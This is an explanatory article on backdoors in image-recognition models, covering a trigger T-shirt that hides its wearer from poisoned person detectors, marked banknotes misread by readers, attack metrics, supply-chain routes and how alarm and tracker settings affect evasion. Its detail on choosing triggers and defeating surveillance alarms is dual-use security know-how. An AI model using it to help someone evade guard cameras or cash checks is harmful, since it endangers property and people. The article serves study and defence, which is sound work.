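# Hidden triggers in image recognition: backdoors that defeat person detectors and banknote checks

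## How a hidden trigger works in a person detector or a banknote reader

A backdoor in an image-recognition model is behaviour that somebody has hidden in the model and that appears only when the picture contains a trigger, which is a chosen object, pattern or mark. On all other pictures the model gives the answers its buyer expects. Researchers have published work on backdoors in neural networks since 2017. The early work was mostly on models that assign one label to a whole photograph, and later work also covered models that find people in camera footage and models that read banknotes.

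Suppose a warehouse has a camera over its gate, with software that draws a box around each person in view and sounds an alarm when a box appears at night. A backdoored version of that software still detects the cleaner, the driver and a burglar in ordinary clothes, but it draws no box around someone wearing one particular shirt. A guard watching the live video would see the intruder, but the software is there so that nobody has to watch. Researchers have produced this effect with a T-shirt from an online shop.

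A banknote reader can fail in the same selective way. A ticket machine might credit the right amount for every note except those with a small mark, which it would read as a different value. In one demonstration, a phone app read a 20-euro note as 500 forints. Cash machines are very different from phone apps, though, and how far this result applies to them depends on what their banknote readers measure.

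### From pixels to boxes

An object detector is a model that draws a labelled box around each object it finds in an image, and a person detector is one that finds people. It contains a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic steps that uses millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network is given images on which people have already drawn the correct boxes, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's boxes resemble theirs. Nobody writes down a rule for what a person looks like, so there is no rule to read afterwards. The weights hold whatever the network has learned, including any backdoor.

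A detector outputs a list of boxes. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in detectors, describes each entry as four coordinates that fix the box and a score for every class of object the detector was trained to recognize. The raw list is far too long because the network proposes several overlapping boxes for one object and some boxes for no object. The software drops boxes whose best score falls below a threshold, and a procedure called non-maximum suppression keeps only the highest-scoring box in each overlapping cluster. With a threshold of 0.5, a person whose box scores 0.93 appears on the screen, but a person whose box scores 0.31 does not.

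Dunnett and colleagues point out that most detectors either have an explicit score for "background" or treat a box with uniformly low scores as background. When a guard camera misses a person, it therefore produces the same output as it would for an empty stretch of pavement, with no error code or gap in the log to investigate.

Detectors come in two main designs. In a two-stage detector, such as those of the R-CNN family, a small network first proposes regions that may contain an object, then the detector classifies each region and refines its box. A one-stage detector, such as those of the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") series, predicts classes and positions together in a single pass. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, write that the two-stage design is generally more accurate but needs more computation,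 while YOLO's speed suits live video. The two-stage detector in their tests was also harder to backdoor through training data alone.

A detector reports both what an object is and where it is, so an attacker can cause more kinds of error than in a model that only labels photographs. Two papers on defences, *ODPure* (2026) and *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), cover the same three attacks, in which the detector mislabels an object, draws a box where there is nothing, or draws no box around an object that is there. Researchers call the last of these a disappearance attack, and it is the main danger for a camera used to guard a gate or steer a vehicle around pedestrians.

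### What a banknote reader measures

A banknote machine has to determine which denomination a note is, whether it is genuine, and whether it is fit for reuse. It can get one of these right and another wrong. *A Survey on Banknote Recognition Methods by Various Sensors* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual order of steps in a self-service machine. The machine scans the note and rejects anything that is plainly not money, such as a piece of newspaper. It then identifies the denomination, which side is up, and which way round the note lies. Next it checks the anti-counterfeiting features that belong to that denomination, and finally it grades the note for dirt and wear. Many machines also read the serial number. This order saves time, which matters in a counter that handles over 1,000 notes a minute. It also follows from the layout of the notes, because the position of a security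 feature depends on the denomination and orientation.

Visible light is usually enough to identify a banknote's denomination. *Deep Learning-Based Multinational Banknote Type and Fitness Classification* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) describes a commercial counting machine in which a sensor records one thin line at a time as the note moves quickly past, and software joins the lines into an image. The machine photographs both sides in visible light and also records the infrared light that passes through the paper.

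Checking whether a note is genuine is harder, and Lee and colleagues consider visible light alone a limited basis for it. They list machines that also use ultraviolet light (which makes some inks and fibres glow), near-infrared light, magnetic sensors and, in some cases, X-rays. Han and Kim (2019), in *Joint Banknote Recognition and Counterfeit Detection Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give an example. Genuine euro notes show a central strip when infrared light passes through them, and the counterfeit they picture lacks it. Genuine dollar notes show a dashed strip in reflected infrared. A counterfeit made on a good colour printer can therefore look right to a shopper but fail an infrared check.

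A banknote's fitness for circulation depends mostly on how dirty it is. A dirty note looks darker in visible and infrared images, and some researchers have used sound to detect dirt, since a layer of grease thickens the paper. A European Central Bank decision, published on EUR-Lex, generally allows customer-operated machines and cash dispensers to put euro notes back into circulation only after a machine that has passed a central bank's test has classified them as both genuine and fit.

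An ordinary phone camera records only visible light, so an app that reads notes for its user mainly identifies the denomination. In a machine that recognises the denomination and checks for counterfeits in separate steps, a backdoor in the denomination model would leave the magnetic and ultraviolet readings unchanged. This gives only partial protection, because Han and Kim observe that a recognition error can also make the counterfeit check fail, since the check relies on the denomination it receives. Their own design combines the steps to save computing time. One small network takes a visible image and two infrared images and returns the denomination, the direction and whether the note is genuine. They did not study tampering, but it seems to follow that one altered set of weights in such a machine could corrupt all three results.

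### The attacker's two aims

Write f for the model, x for an ordinary image and y for the correct answer. Write T(x) for the same image with the trigger in it, and t for the answer the attacker wants. The attacker then needs two things to hold:

f(x) = y, for ordinary images

f(T(x)) = t, for images that contain the trigger

For a banknote reader, t is a denomination or the word "genuine". In a disappearance attack on a person detector, y is a list of boxes, and t is the same list with one box missing.

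Real models make mistakes, so the equations are an ideal. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) restates the aims in measurable terms. The backdoored model should perform about as well as a clean one on ordinary test images, and should misbehave with high probability on images with the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which named the problem for many researchers, makes the first aim easier to meet. The backdoored model only has to reach a minimum accuracy set by the buyer, so it can be slightly worse than a clean model and still pass. This seems more realistic, because a buyer who has outsourced the training has no clean version of the model to compare with, and takes the minimum from experience, from a simpler model built in-house or from the contract.

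### Counting successes and failures

The two aims correspond to two measurements. Clean accuracy is how well the model performs on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the result the attacker intended. In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write these as the probabilities Pr[f(x) = y] and Pr[f(T(x)) = t], respectively.

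Suppose a banknote reader correctly identifies 9,900 of 10,000 ordinary notes and misreads 190 of 200 marked notes as the denomination the attacker chose. Its clean accuracy is 99% and the attack success rate is 95%. The 200 marked notes should not include any that already have the target denomination, because a working reader would give that answer even without a backdoor. Guo and colleagues leave that class out of the calculation for this reason.

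Clean accuracy takes some work to define for a detector, because a predicted box can be partly right. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Suppose both boxes are 100 pixels wide and 200 pixels tall, and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other. They share 16,000 square pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A box is commonly accepted when its IoU is at least 0.5.

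Average precision is the area under a curve of precision against recall. Suppose the test images contain four people and a detector draws five person boxes, which in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Going down the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall is the share of the four people found so far. The first two boxes bring recall to 50% with precision at 100%. The next correct box brings recall to 75%, with precision at 75% because three of the first four boxes are right. Recall goes no higher because the detector misses the fourth person. The average precision for people is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of this figure over all classes of object. *CIS-BA* (2025), a paper on backdoors in real-world detection, reports it in the two usual forms, mAP50, which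 applies the IoU rule of 0.5, and mAP50:95, which averages over increasingly strict rules from 0.5 to 0.95.

Because mAP averages over classes, it can hide a failure in one of them. If a detector has an average precision of 0.80 in each of 20 classes and then misses every person, with the other classes unchanged, its mAP falls only to 0.76. A fall in mAP can also overstate how many people disappear, because duplicate and badly placed boxes lower mAP even when the person is still plainly visible in the output. Dunnett and colleagues therefore object to measuring disappearance by the fall in mAP on triggered images, and they count object by object instead.

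The same study shows how a high attack success rate can mislead. On the COCO collection of everyday photographs, an earlier attack that aimed to relabel objects had a 99.45% success rate against one detector, counting every object that received the attacker's label. But the detector also kept the correct label for 75.94% of the objects, so a system that reacts to any box marked "person" would still have reacted in most of those cases.

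In video, an attack can succeed in most frames and still fail. Ma and colleagues and *CIS-BA* count success as a share of frames. In a ten-second clip at 60 frames a second, an attack success rate of 95% leaves 30 frames in which the detector finds the person. The attack has failed if detection in a single frame sets off the alarm, but it may well have worked if the alarm requires a continuous second of detection. *CIS-BA* also measures the false trigger rate, the share of frames without the trigger in which the backdoor still goes off. This matters to the attacker because somebody will notice a backdoor that often goes off by accident.

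### BadNets and the stop sign

Gu and colleagues, at New York University, began with a model that recognises handwritten digits. When an image had a small bright mark in the corner, the backdoored model mislabelled over 99% of digits as intended. Its average error on ordinary digits was slightly lower than that of a model without the backdoor. They then backdoored a two-stage detector for American traffic signs so that it classified stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever a sticker the size of a Post-it note was on the sign, and they tested three such stickers.

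| Detector | Average accuracy, ordinary images | Speed-limit signs, ordinary images | Stop signs with sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Backdoored, yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Backdoored, picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Backdoored, picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The averages barely change, and the paper relies on them to claim that the backdoored detectors would pass validation. But in the detector with the bomb sticker as its trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by 12 points. A buyer who checked each class separately and knew how accurate a detector without a backdoor could be might have questioned that drop. Later attacks leave less of this kind of evidence.

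In most of these tests, the researchers added the stickers to photographs by computer. They also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence. One photograph can't show whether such triggers work reliably in front of a real camera, and that question remained open for years.

### Where a backdoor can enter

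A company that wants a person detector seldom makes every part of it itself. The training data is the easiest part to overlook. Someone has to photograph many scenes and draw a box around every person, and companies often pay outsiders to do it. An attacker among those outsiders can plant a backdoor without touching the model by adding or altering training examples, which is called data poisoning. Ma and colleagues note that checking such data is costly because each image contains several objects, and a few wrong boxes look like ordinary carelessness. However, the company has the data and can inspect it.

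If the buyer outsources the training itself, that advantage shrinks. The trainer controls the examples and the training settings, and hands over only the finished weights. According to Guo and colleagues, the buyer can then act only after training, by running inputs through the model and checking the outputs or, in some cases, by examining its internals.

Many buyers download a model that somebody else has trained and adapt it with a modest amount of their own data. Gu and colleagues found that this weakened a backdoor considerably but did not remove it. They retrained the final layers of their backdoored American sign model on clean images of Swedish signs. On ordinary Swedish signs, the retrained model was 74.9% accurate, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model adapted from one without a backdoor. With the trigger present, its accuracy dropped to 61.6%, while the other model's was 70.2%.

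Finally, an attacker can leave the training alone and replace the finished model file. *BadNets* examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular public collection of pretrained models, and found one model whose published checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes) did not match its file. The paper suggests this was an innocent oversight. None of the 24 comments on the model's page mentioned the mismatch. Another 22 models linked from the collection had no checksum. Abbasi and colleagues stress that tampering after training may leave no sign in the training data, so a buyer who has audited every image can still install a backdoored model. Some attacks in their survey alter the weights in the memory of the device running the model.

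The balance between these routes is probably different for banknote readers. Images of counterfeits are hard to get, and Han and Kim obtained theirs from the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve. Such suppliers are unlikely to poison the data. But the developer still has to send the model file to the machine, both at first and with every update, and an attacker could tamper with it on the way.

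### Patches and blind spots

An attacker can also fool a detector that nobody has tampered with by using an adversarial patch. This is a pattern that the attacker computes, usually by running many trial images through a model, so that the model fails when the pattern is in view. Researchers have printed such patches on cardboard and T-shirts, which hid the people carrying or wearing them from detectors. In a photograph, the result would look just like a disappearance attack.

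To use an adversarial patch, an attacker has to find a pattern to which an existing model happens to be vulnerable, and that pattern is often garish. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the object first and makes the model learn to respond to it, so the object can be an ordinary garment. Ma and colleagues argue that patches therefore work less well in real conditions, where movement, distance, angle and creases in the cloth all degrade the computed pattern. However, a patch attacker has the large advantage of not needing access to the supply chain.

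A blind spot, unlike a backdoor, is an unintended error. A detector may miss people who are crouching, or people in dark clothes at dusk, because its training images contained too few of them. Adding images of crouching people would probably help, but it would not remove a backdoor triggered by a particular shirt. Gu and colleagues also expect backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial inputs are solved because, they argue, neural networks are meant to pick out properties of an image and treat them specially.

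If an untouched model trained for the same task is available, comparing it with the suspect model is a practical way to tell the cases apart. A trigger should have little effect on the untouched model beyond hiding whatever it covers. In the *BadNets* experiments, the yellow square lowered the untouched detector's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because it hid part of the sign. In a version of the attack meant to cause any wrong label, the same square lowered the backdoored detector's accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3%. The backdoor accounts only for the difference between those two drops, so an attack success rate reported without such a comparison somewhat overstates the backdoor's effect.

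### Why an ordinary acceptance test finds nothing

Before installing a model, a careful buyer tests it on images that the supplier has never seen. Suppose a backdoored model g gives the same answers as a clean model f on every image without the trigger. If no test image contains the trigger, the two models get identical scores however many images the buyer uses, so the test gives no evidence about which model the buyer has. In practice, g differs a little from f on ordinary images, sometimes for the better, but a buyer without a clean copy cannot tell that difference from the usual variation between training runs.

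If a model makes no mistakes on 10,000 randomly chosen images, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate on similar images is below about 3 in 10,000. This bound does not apply to images containing an object that the test left out. An attacker can choose such an object as the trigger and keep it away from the site until the day it is needed.

Randomly sampling real footage hardly helps a buyer find the trigger. If one image in a million contained it, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, the buyer would see only one missed person, and nothing would distinguish that miss from the detector's ordinary errors. A detector that finds 95% of people misses 500 in every 10,000.

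Testers cannot rule out a hidden trigger by trying out objects, because the possibilities are endless and the attacker needs only one that wasn't tried. They can dress volunteers in various shirts, hats and bags, or scribble on banknotes, and each object that causes no failure becomes a less likely trigger, at least for the lighting and distance of the test. A test deck, the set of genuine and counterfeit notes with which an examiner tests a banknote machine, has the same limit. If no note in the deck bears the attacker's mark, a clean reader and a backdoored one can both pass, however large the deck is.

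## A T-shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector

An object works as a trigger only if the detector recognises it through a real camera, on a moving person and in whatever light there is. Hua Ma, of the Australian science agency CSIRO, and colleagues tested this with a T-shirt. *Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) first described the experiments. Ma and colleagues presented a revised version at a computer security conference in Hanoi in 2025, with more tests on shirts that resemble the trigger.

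### The shirt and the videos

The trigger was a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, which the researchers bought from the Chinese online retailer Pinduoduo for about $3.50. They had tried a hat in a preliminary study, but a guard might ask a visitor to take off a hat and would be unlikely to ask them to take off a T-shirt. They wanted the detector to ignore a person only when both the blue cloth and the bear were in view, so it should still draw a box around someone wearing the same shirt in another colour.

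During training, a detector treats any part of an image without a box as background. If people in the blue shirt have no boxes in the training images, the detector learns to treat anyone in that shirt as background.

About 3% of the training images were of this kind, so a buyer who looked at 100 training images picked at random would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A few missing boxes could, however, pass for careless labelling.

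The researchers then shot 19 test videos, about 11,800 frames, on an iPhone 11, each in a single take and without editing. The settings included a small meeting room, a corridor, an open space outdoors, the ramp of an underground car park, a basketball court with more than ten people, and a crowded canteen. In one video the camera moved around a standing person. Apart from the wearer, the people in the canteen did not know about the experiment.

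None of the wearers in these videos appeared in the training images, so the detectors had not learned to ignore certain people. In a separate test, five students stood together in shirts of the same design and took turns wearing the blue one. The detector missed whoever had it on.

The test is closer to 19 short scenes than to thousands of separate trials, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. At 60 frames a second, the 11,800 frames last about three and a quarter minutes.

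The researchers tested three one-stage detectors (YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet) and one two-stage detector (Faster R-CNN). All four were trained to detect the same 20 classes of object, including people, bicycles, chairs and potted plants.

### Results by scene

The table shows the attack success rate, which here is the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer. For the three one-stage detectors, the attacker altered only the training data. For Faster R-CNN, the researchers tried that first, then also let the attacker control the training.

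| Scene | Videos | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet | Faster R-CNN, data only | Faster R-CNN, data and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting room, 1 to 2 m | 3 | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% | 4.0% | 89.2% |
| Corridor, up to 5 m | 1 | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% | 1.6% | 98.7% |
| Camera moving around the wearer, up to 1 m | 1 | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 3.8% | 97.4% |
| Open space outdoors, up to 7 m | 5 | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% | 5.3% | 95.0% |
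| Car-park ramp, up to 8 m | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58.4% | 100% |
| Basketball court, up to 10 m | 3 | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 3.0% | 88.5% |
| Canteen, under 4 m | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | not reported | 100% |

The paper lists the Faster R-CNN results for each video, and the scene averages in the last two columns are calculated from them. The table leaves out one car-park video in which the wearer walked away from the camera and the bear was out of sight.

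Of these scenes, the car-park ramp is the most like a real guard post, because the phone stood where a surveillance camera might and people walked up towards it out of the dark. All three one-stage detectors missed the wearer in every frame.

YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 found the wearer most often in the meeting room, from only a metre or two away. In one of those videos the wearer turned in a full circle, and YOLOv3 missed them in 82.9% of frames. Ma and colleagues suggest that poor indoor light was responsible, but that explanation doesn't fit well with the results from the car park, where the light was also poor. Turning, which takes the bear partly out of view, may matter more, but YOLOv4 had its lowest score in a meeting-room video where the wearer faced the camera throughout. It is hard to separate the causes with so few videos for each combination of light, distance and movement.

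The scoring also favours the attack a little, because Ma and colleagues count the wearer as hidden whenever the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes, measured as IoU, is below 0.5. A box around only the head and chest might cover 40% of the correct box, giving an IoU of 0.4. That frame would count as a success for the attacker, although an alarm that reacts to any person box would go off. The paper does not report how many of the successful frames contained such a box.

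The paper also doesn't give the miss rate of a clean detector on the same videos, so some of the misses could be ordinary errors. Such errors probably make up a small share of the misses in most scenes, because the backdoored detectors generally found the other people in the same frames.

### Accuracy on ordinary images

A buyer who tested these models on ordinary photographs would have had little reason to reject them. The next table gives their mAP50 over all 20 classes and their average precision for people alone, both measured on a standard test set.

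| Detector | All classes, clean model | All classes, backdoored model | People, clean model | People, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 86.19 | 86.14 | 89.20 | 88.70 |
| YOLOv4 | 85.15 | 86.29 | 89.75 | 89.86 |
| CenterNet | 76.50 | 76.53 | 81.34 | 82.14 |
| Faster R-CNN, data and training | 79.81 | 79.78 | 83.49 | 84.63 |

YOLOv3 lost 0.05 points overall, and YOLOv4 gained more than a point. Ma and colleagues attribute such gains to the extra training on clean images that the models received along with the backdoor, so a slight improvement would not have shown a buyer that a model was sound.

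In the *BadNets* traffic-sign experiment, checking each class separately could have raised suspicion, because one backdoored detector had lost accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs. The same check would have helped much less here. Some classes changed noticeably (CenterNet lost 4.7 points on potted plants, and YOLOv4 gained 5.5 on cows), but the changes went in both directions and had no obvious connection with the attack. For people, the class the attacker targeted, the only loss was half a point in YOLOv3.

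### Why the two-stage detector held out

The altered training data had much less effect on Faster R-CNN, which missed the wearer in 14.26% of frames on average. Ma and colleagues attribute this to how a two-stage detector learns to propose regions. It learns what background looks like from a random sample of regions in each image, which seldom includes the unmarked wearer.

Results varied widely around the 14% average, however. In two of the three car-park videos, Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 89.16% and 80.75% of frames. In the other 14 videos, including one from the same ramp, the average was only about 4%. The paper does not explain the two exceptions. *Dangerous Cloak* claimed that data poisoning alone cannot backdoor such a detector, but these two videos show that it sometimes can. A company that had chosen Faster R-CNN for its resistance might have been badly exposed at its garage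 entrance, even though the detector was fairly safe in the corridor and on the court.

When the attacker also controlled training, the average rose to 94.00%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. This control let the attacker ensure that the model learned to connect the shirt with background, which random sampling had mostly prevented.

An outside firm that only labels images could backdoor one of the one-stage detectors. To reliably backdoor Faster R-CNN with this study's methods, an attacker would have to train the model or have access to the training system. A buyer who trains a two-stage detector in-house therefore closes off the more dangerous route, control of the training, but still has to check the data.

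### What survived retraining

Users often retrain a finished model for their own purposes. To imitate this, Ma and colleagues retrained the backdoored CenterNet model to recognise elephants and stop signs in addition to the original 20 classes, using photographs from two public collections. They let only part of the network change at first, and later all of it. Retraining lowered the average attack success rate from 98.95% to 78.54%.

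In the four videos that the researchers shot within about two metres, the retrained detector still missed the wearer in every frame. In the other 12, it missed the wearer in about 71% of frames on average, and the lowest figure for any video was 52.56%. Retraining seems to have weakened the backdoor mainly at longer range, where the bear is small in the image.

The benefit of retraining would therefore depend on where the camera was. The shirt would work as well as before at a reception desk, but at a perimeter fence the detector would now find the wearer in more than a quarter of the frames, which could be enough to trigger an alarm. In their first version, Ma and colleagues expected longer retraining to reduce the effect further, but they did not test this.

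### When the detector found the wearer

The backdoor depended heavily on the bear. In the car-park video that isn't in the table, three people walked down the ramp with their backs to the camera. The wearer's blue shirt was still visible but the bear was not, and the detector missed the wearer in only 5 of 661 frames. This is the best evidence that the shirt, rather than the place or the light, caused the disappearances on the ramp.

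A second camera facing the other way would therefore often have detected the wearer of this shirt, even if it ran the same backdoored model. But an attacker might choose a trigger that is visible from more than one side, so adding a second camera isn't a general remedy.

The detector still drew boxes around people wearing shirts of the same design in other colours. Ma and colleagues also bought three blue T-shirts with different patterns and filmed a short video of each. The detector missed the wearers in 0.42%, 14.5% and 0% of frames.

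If a detector misses someone in an ordinary blue shirt in 14.5% of frames, or about one in seven, and finds everyone else, a tester could notice the difference without ever having seen the bear. That makes the trigger slightly easier to find than the attacker intended. But the other two shirts provided almost no clue, and a tester would have needed some reason to try blue shirts in the first place.

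### A shirt that needs no backdoor

In 2020, Xu, Zhang and colleagues tried to hide people from a person detector without tampering with it. In *Adversarial T-shirt!*, they computed an adversarial pattern and printed it on a white T-shirt. An earlier pattern had worked on stiff cardboard but did poorly on cloth. The new one accounted for how a shirt creases when its wearer moves.

When the researchers digitally added the pattern to test videos, the one-stage detector YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 74% of frames. When they used an iPhone X to film people wearing the printed shirt, the figure fell to 57%. Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 61% of frames in the digital test and 47% in the filmed one. The cardboard pattern, printed on a shirt for comparison, hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18% of frames.

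The printed shirt's success also depended on viewing angle, distance and the wearer's pose. It worked well up to about 20 degrees and 4 metres. Its success dropped sharply at 30 degrees, because part of the pattern was out of view, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not see the pattern clearly. Against YOLOv2, the shirt succeeded in 63% of frames when the wearer ran in place but in only 32% when the wearer sat down.

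*Dangerous Cloak* compares the two kinds of shirt. Outdoors, the adversarial shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 47% of frames, and the bear shirt hid its wearer from the backdoored YOLOv3 in 99.29%. The paper calls this only a general comparison because the test videos were different. The two figures would measure different threats even if the videos were identical.

The adversarial shirt's 57% success rate applies to a detector that nobody has altered, so someone wearing the shirt has some chance of hiding from any camera that uses that model. The backdoor's 99% applies only after an attacker has tampered with the data or the training. If one in 1,000 installed detectors had the backdoor, a person in the bear shirt who walked past a randomly chosen camera would have about a one in 1,000 chance of going undetected. But an attacker who had tampered with the detector at a particular site would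 know where to go, and if a large supplier shipped the same backdoored model to every customer, the chance of evading a random camera would no longer be small.

On Faster R-CNN, the backdoor's success depended heavily on the attacker's access. It worked 14% of the time when the attacker could only poison the data, and 94% when the attacker controlled the training. The adversarial shirt, which involved no tampering, hid its wearer in 47% of frames. These figures come from different tests, so the exact gaps are not reliable, but an attacker who could only poison a two-stage detector's data might well have done better with a printed pattern.

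A printed pattern doesn't transfer easily from one detector to another, though. In computer tests by Xu and colleagues, a pattern made for one of the two detectors fooled the other in only 10% to 13% of frames. A pattern made for both at once did better than that, but it was less effective against each detector than a pattern made for that one alone. The attacker therefore needs to know which detector a site uses, and preferably to have a copy.

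The two threats also require different precautions. Verifying the origin of every model file does not protect against adversarial shirts, and training a detector to resist computed patterns would not necessarily remove a backdoor triggered by an ordinary blue shirt.

### Limits of the tests

The detectors Ma and colleagues studied are old by now. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, YOLOv3 from 2018, CenterNet from 2019 and YOLOv4 from 2020. Newer detectors that learn from boxes drawn by people could presumably acquire the same backdoor. The percentages may not hold for them, though, because the large difference between Faster R-CNN and the other three shows how much the results can depend on a detector's design.

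The measurements also cover only one garment and one phone camera. The phone was a recent iPhone, which produces sharp colour images, and it was held at about the height of the people it filmed. Many security cameras hang high on a wall, compress their video heavily or switch to black and white at night. In black and white, the blue shirt would look much the same as the shirts in other colours. The detector might then find the wearer, or it might start to miss people in the other shirts as well. Nobody in the videos was much more than 10 metres away, which is a short distance for a camera that watches a fence or a car park.

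The results may also overstate how well the attack works. The first version of the YOLOv3 attack averaged 85.88%. After the researchers strengthened it for poor light and long distances, it averaged 97.88% on the same videos. An attacker who could not rehearse at the target site might get a result closer to 85.88%.

### From frames to visits

All these rates are shares of frames, but a guard needs to know whether the alarm will go off at some point during a visit. Official tests of alarm software have measured this. The UK Home Office's *The i-LIDS User Guide* (2011) describes intruder tests in which the software had ten seconds to raise an alarm after an intrusion began, and the examiners counted the whole intrusion as either detected or missed.

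If frames were independent, a detector that misses the wearer in a share p of frames would miss the wearer in all n frames of a visit with probability pⁿ. A ten-second visit at 60 frames a second has 600 frames, so with p = 0.99 this probability is about 0.2%. An alarm that needs only one detection would almost certainly go off, even though the attack succeeds in 99% of frames. If the alarm needs six detections in a row, the chance that any given six consecutive frames set it off is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion, so it would practically never go off.

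In real video, a detector that finds the wearer in one frame will probably do so in the next, for example because a fold in the cloth still hides the bear. Detections therefore come in runs, which makes both a visit with no detections and six detections in a row more likely than if the frames were independent.

The videos are a better guide than the formula. In a video with a success rate of exactly 100%, the detector never found the wearer, so the attack would have defeated even the most sensitive alarm. The following count of such videos leaves out the canteen and the video from behind.

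| Detector | Average share of frames | Videos without a single detection |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 97.88% | 11 of 16 |
| YOLOv4 | 98.64% | 9 of 16 |
| CenterNet | 98.95% | 12 of 16 |
| CenterNet after retraining | 78.54% | 4 of 16 |
| Faster R-CNN, data and training | 94.00% | 4 of 16 |
| Faster R-CNN, data only | 14.26% | 0 of 16 |

The attack looks weaker by this measure, but still serious. YOLOv4 missed the wearer in 98.64% of frames, yet it found them at least once in 7 of the 16 videos. Faster R-CNN and the retrained CenterNet differ widely in the first column but are equal in the second, so an average over frames can be a poor guide to which detector would protect a building better.

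A less sensitive alarm would help the attacker. If it required 12 consecutive frames of detection, or a fifth of a second, YOLOv4 would have failed to raise it in at least 12 of the 16 videos, because three more contain only about two to five frames with a detection. Operators have good reason to want such a delay, since it prevents false alarms from a stray box in a single frame, but it also makes the alarm ignore brief detections that occur when a backdoor fails.

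Even the count of complete disappearances may be too high. In the video where the camera moved around the wearer, the camera started behind them. Ma and colleagues write that the wearer got a box when the bear was out of view, but they also report a 100% success rate for YOLOv3 and CenterNet in this video. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the count leaves out the frames without the bear, in which a real system could have raised an alarm. Ma and colleagues do not explain how they treated those frames.

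Many systems also use a tracker, which links the boxes from successive frames into the path of one object. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes common settings for driving at 30 frames a second. The tracker accepts a new object after 6 frames of steady detection and drops it only after 60 frames without a match. The paper concludes that an attack that only hides objects from the detector must succeed in over 98% of frames to remove one already being tracked. If frames were independent, an attack with a 98% success rate would have about a 30% chance of hiding the object for 60 frames in a row.

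With a tracker, it matters a lot which way the wearer is facing when they come into view. Someone who appears with the bear towards the camera may never be tracked, while someone who first appears from behind will probably be tracked before they turn around, and must then stay hidden for two seconds before the system drops them. None of the test clips lasts longer than 22 seconds, and most show people who face the camera or walk towards it. A burglar who has to enter, look around and leave would give the detector more chances to detect them.

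The wearer may also know nothing about the attack. Ma and colleagues describe an attacker who uses a company's uniform as the trigger, so that a self-driving car fails to detect employees wearing it. A car has much less time to react than a guard. At 50 kilometres an hour it covers about 28 metres in two seconds, so failing to detect someone for even that long could be enough to cause a collision.

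## Whether triggers made on a computer work in front of a real camera

Ma and colleagues used photographs of the real bear T-shirt to plant their backdoor, and the shirt then triggered it when filmed. In most research on backdoors in detectors, researchers instead paste a small pattern, often a plain coloured square, onto objects in an existing collection of photographs. They train a detector on the result and test it on other photographs with the same pattern pasted in. This gives them thousands of test cases without taking new photographs, but it doesn't show whether a printed copy of the pattern would work in the street.

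### Patterns pasted into photographs

*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) introduced the terms used in this line of work. It defined the wrong-label, false-box and disappearance attacks, and a fourth in which one trigger changes the labels of all the objects in the picture. Chan and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and reported that retraining a backdoored detector on a different clean dataset did not remove the backdoor.

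To use a pasted pattern against a live camera, an attacker would have to edit the video before it reaches the detector. *CIS-BA* describes this as impractical for real-time systems. It would also gain the attacker little, since someone with that much access could erase themselves from the picture. The pasted pattern therefore threatens a guarded gate only if a physical copy has the same effect.

Early claims conflicted about whether these attacks work in front of a real camera. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended the disappearance attack from one chosen class to any object with the trigger on it, and reported that it worked in digital and physical tests. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) described existing attacks on detectors as effective only in the digital world. Its own attack was meant to tolerate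 changes in distance and in the object's angle, and its conclusion reports success in digital, virtual and real-world tests.

### Size and position

A pattern pasted into images on a computer has nearly the same pixels every time, but a printed one changes in size, position and angle as the person carrying it moves, and it picks up shadow and blur. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of size and position separately, using DETR, a detector built around a transformer, a type of network that relates every part of an image to every other part.

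In a test of mislabelling, the detector was trained with a pattern 50 pixels wide and then tested with the pattern at different sizes. The attack worked 87% of the time at 50 pixels, about 70% at 100 pixels and less than 10% at 10 pixels. A sticker that appears 50 pixels wide at 2 metres from the camera appears only 10 pixels wide at 10 metres, so this backdoor would have failed once a person had walked away from the camera for a few seconds.

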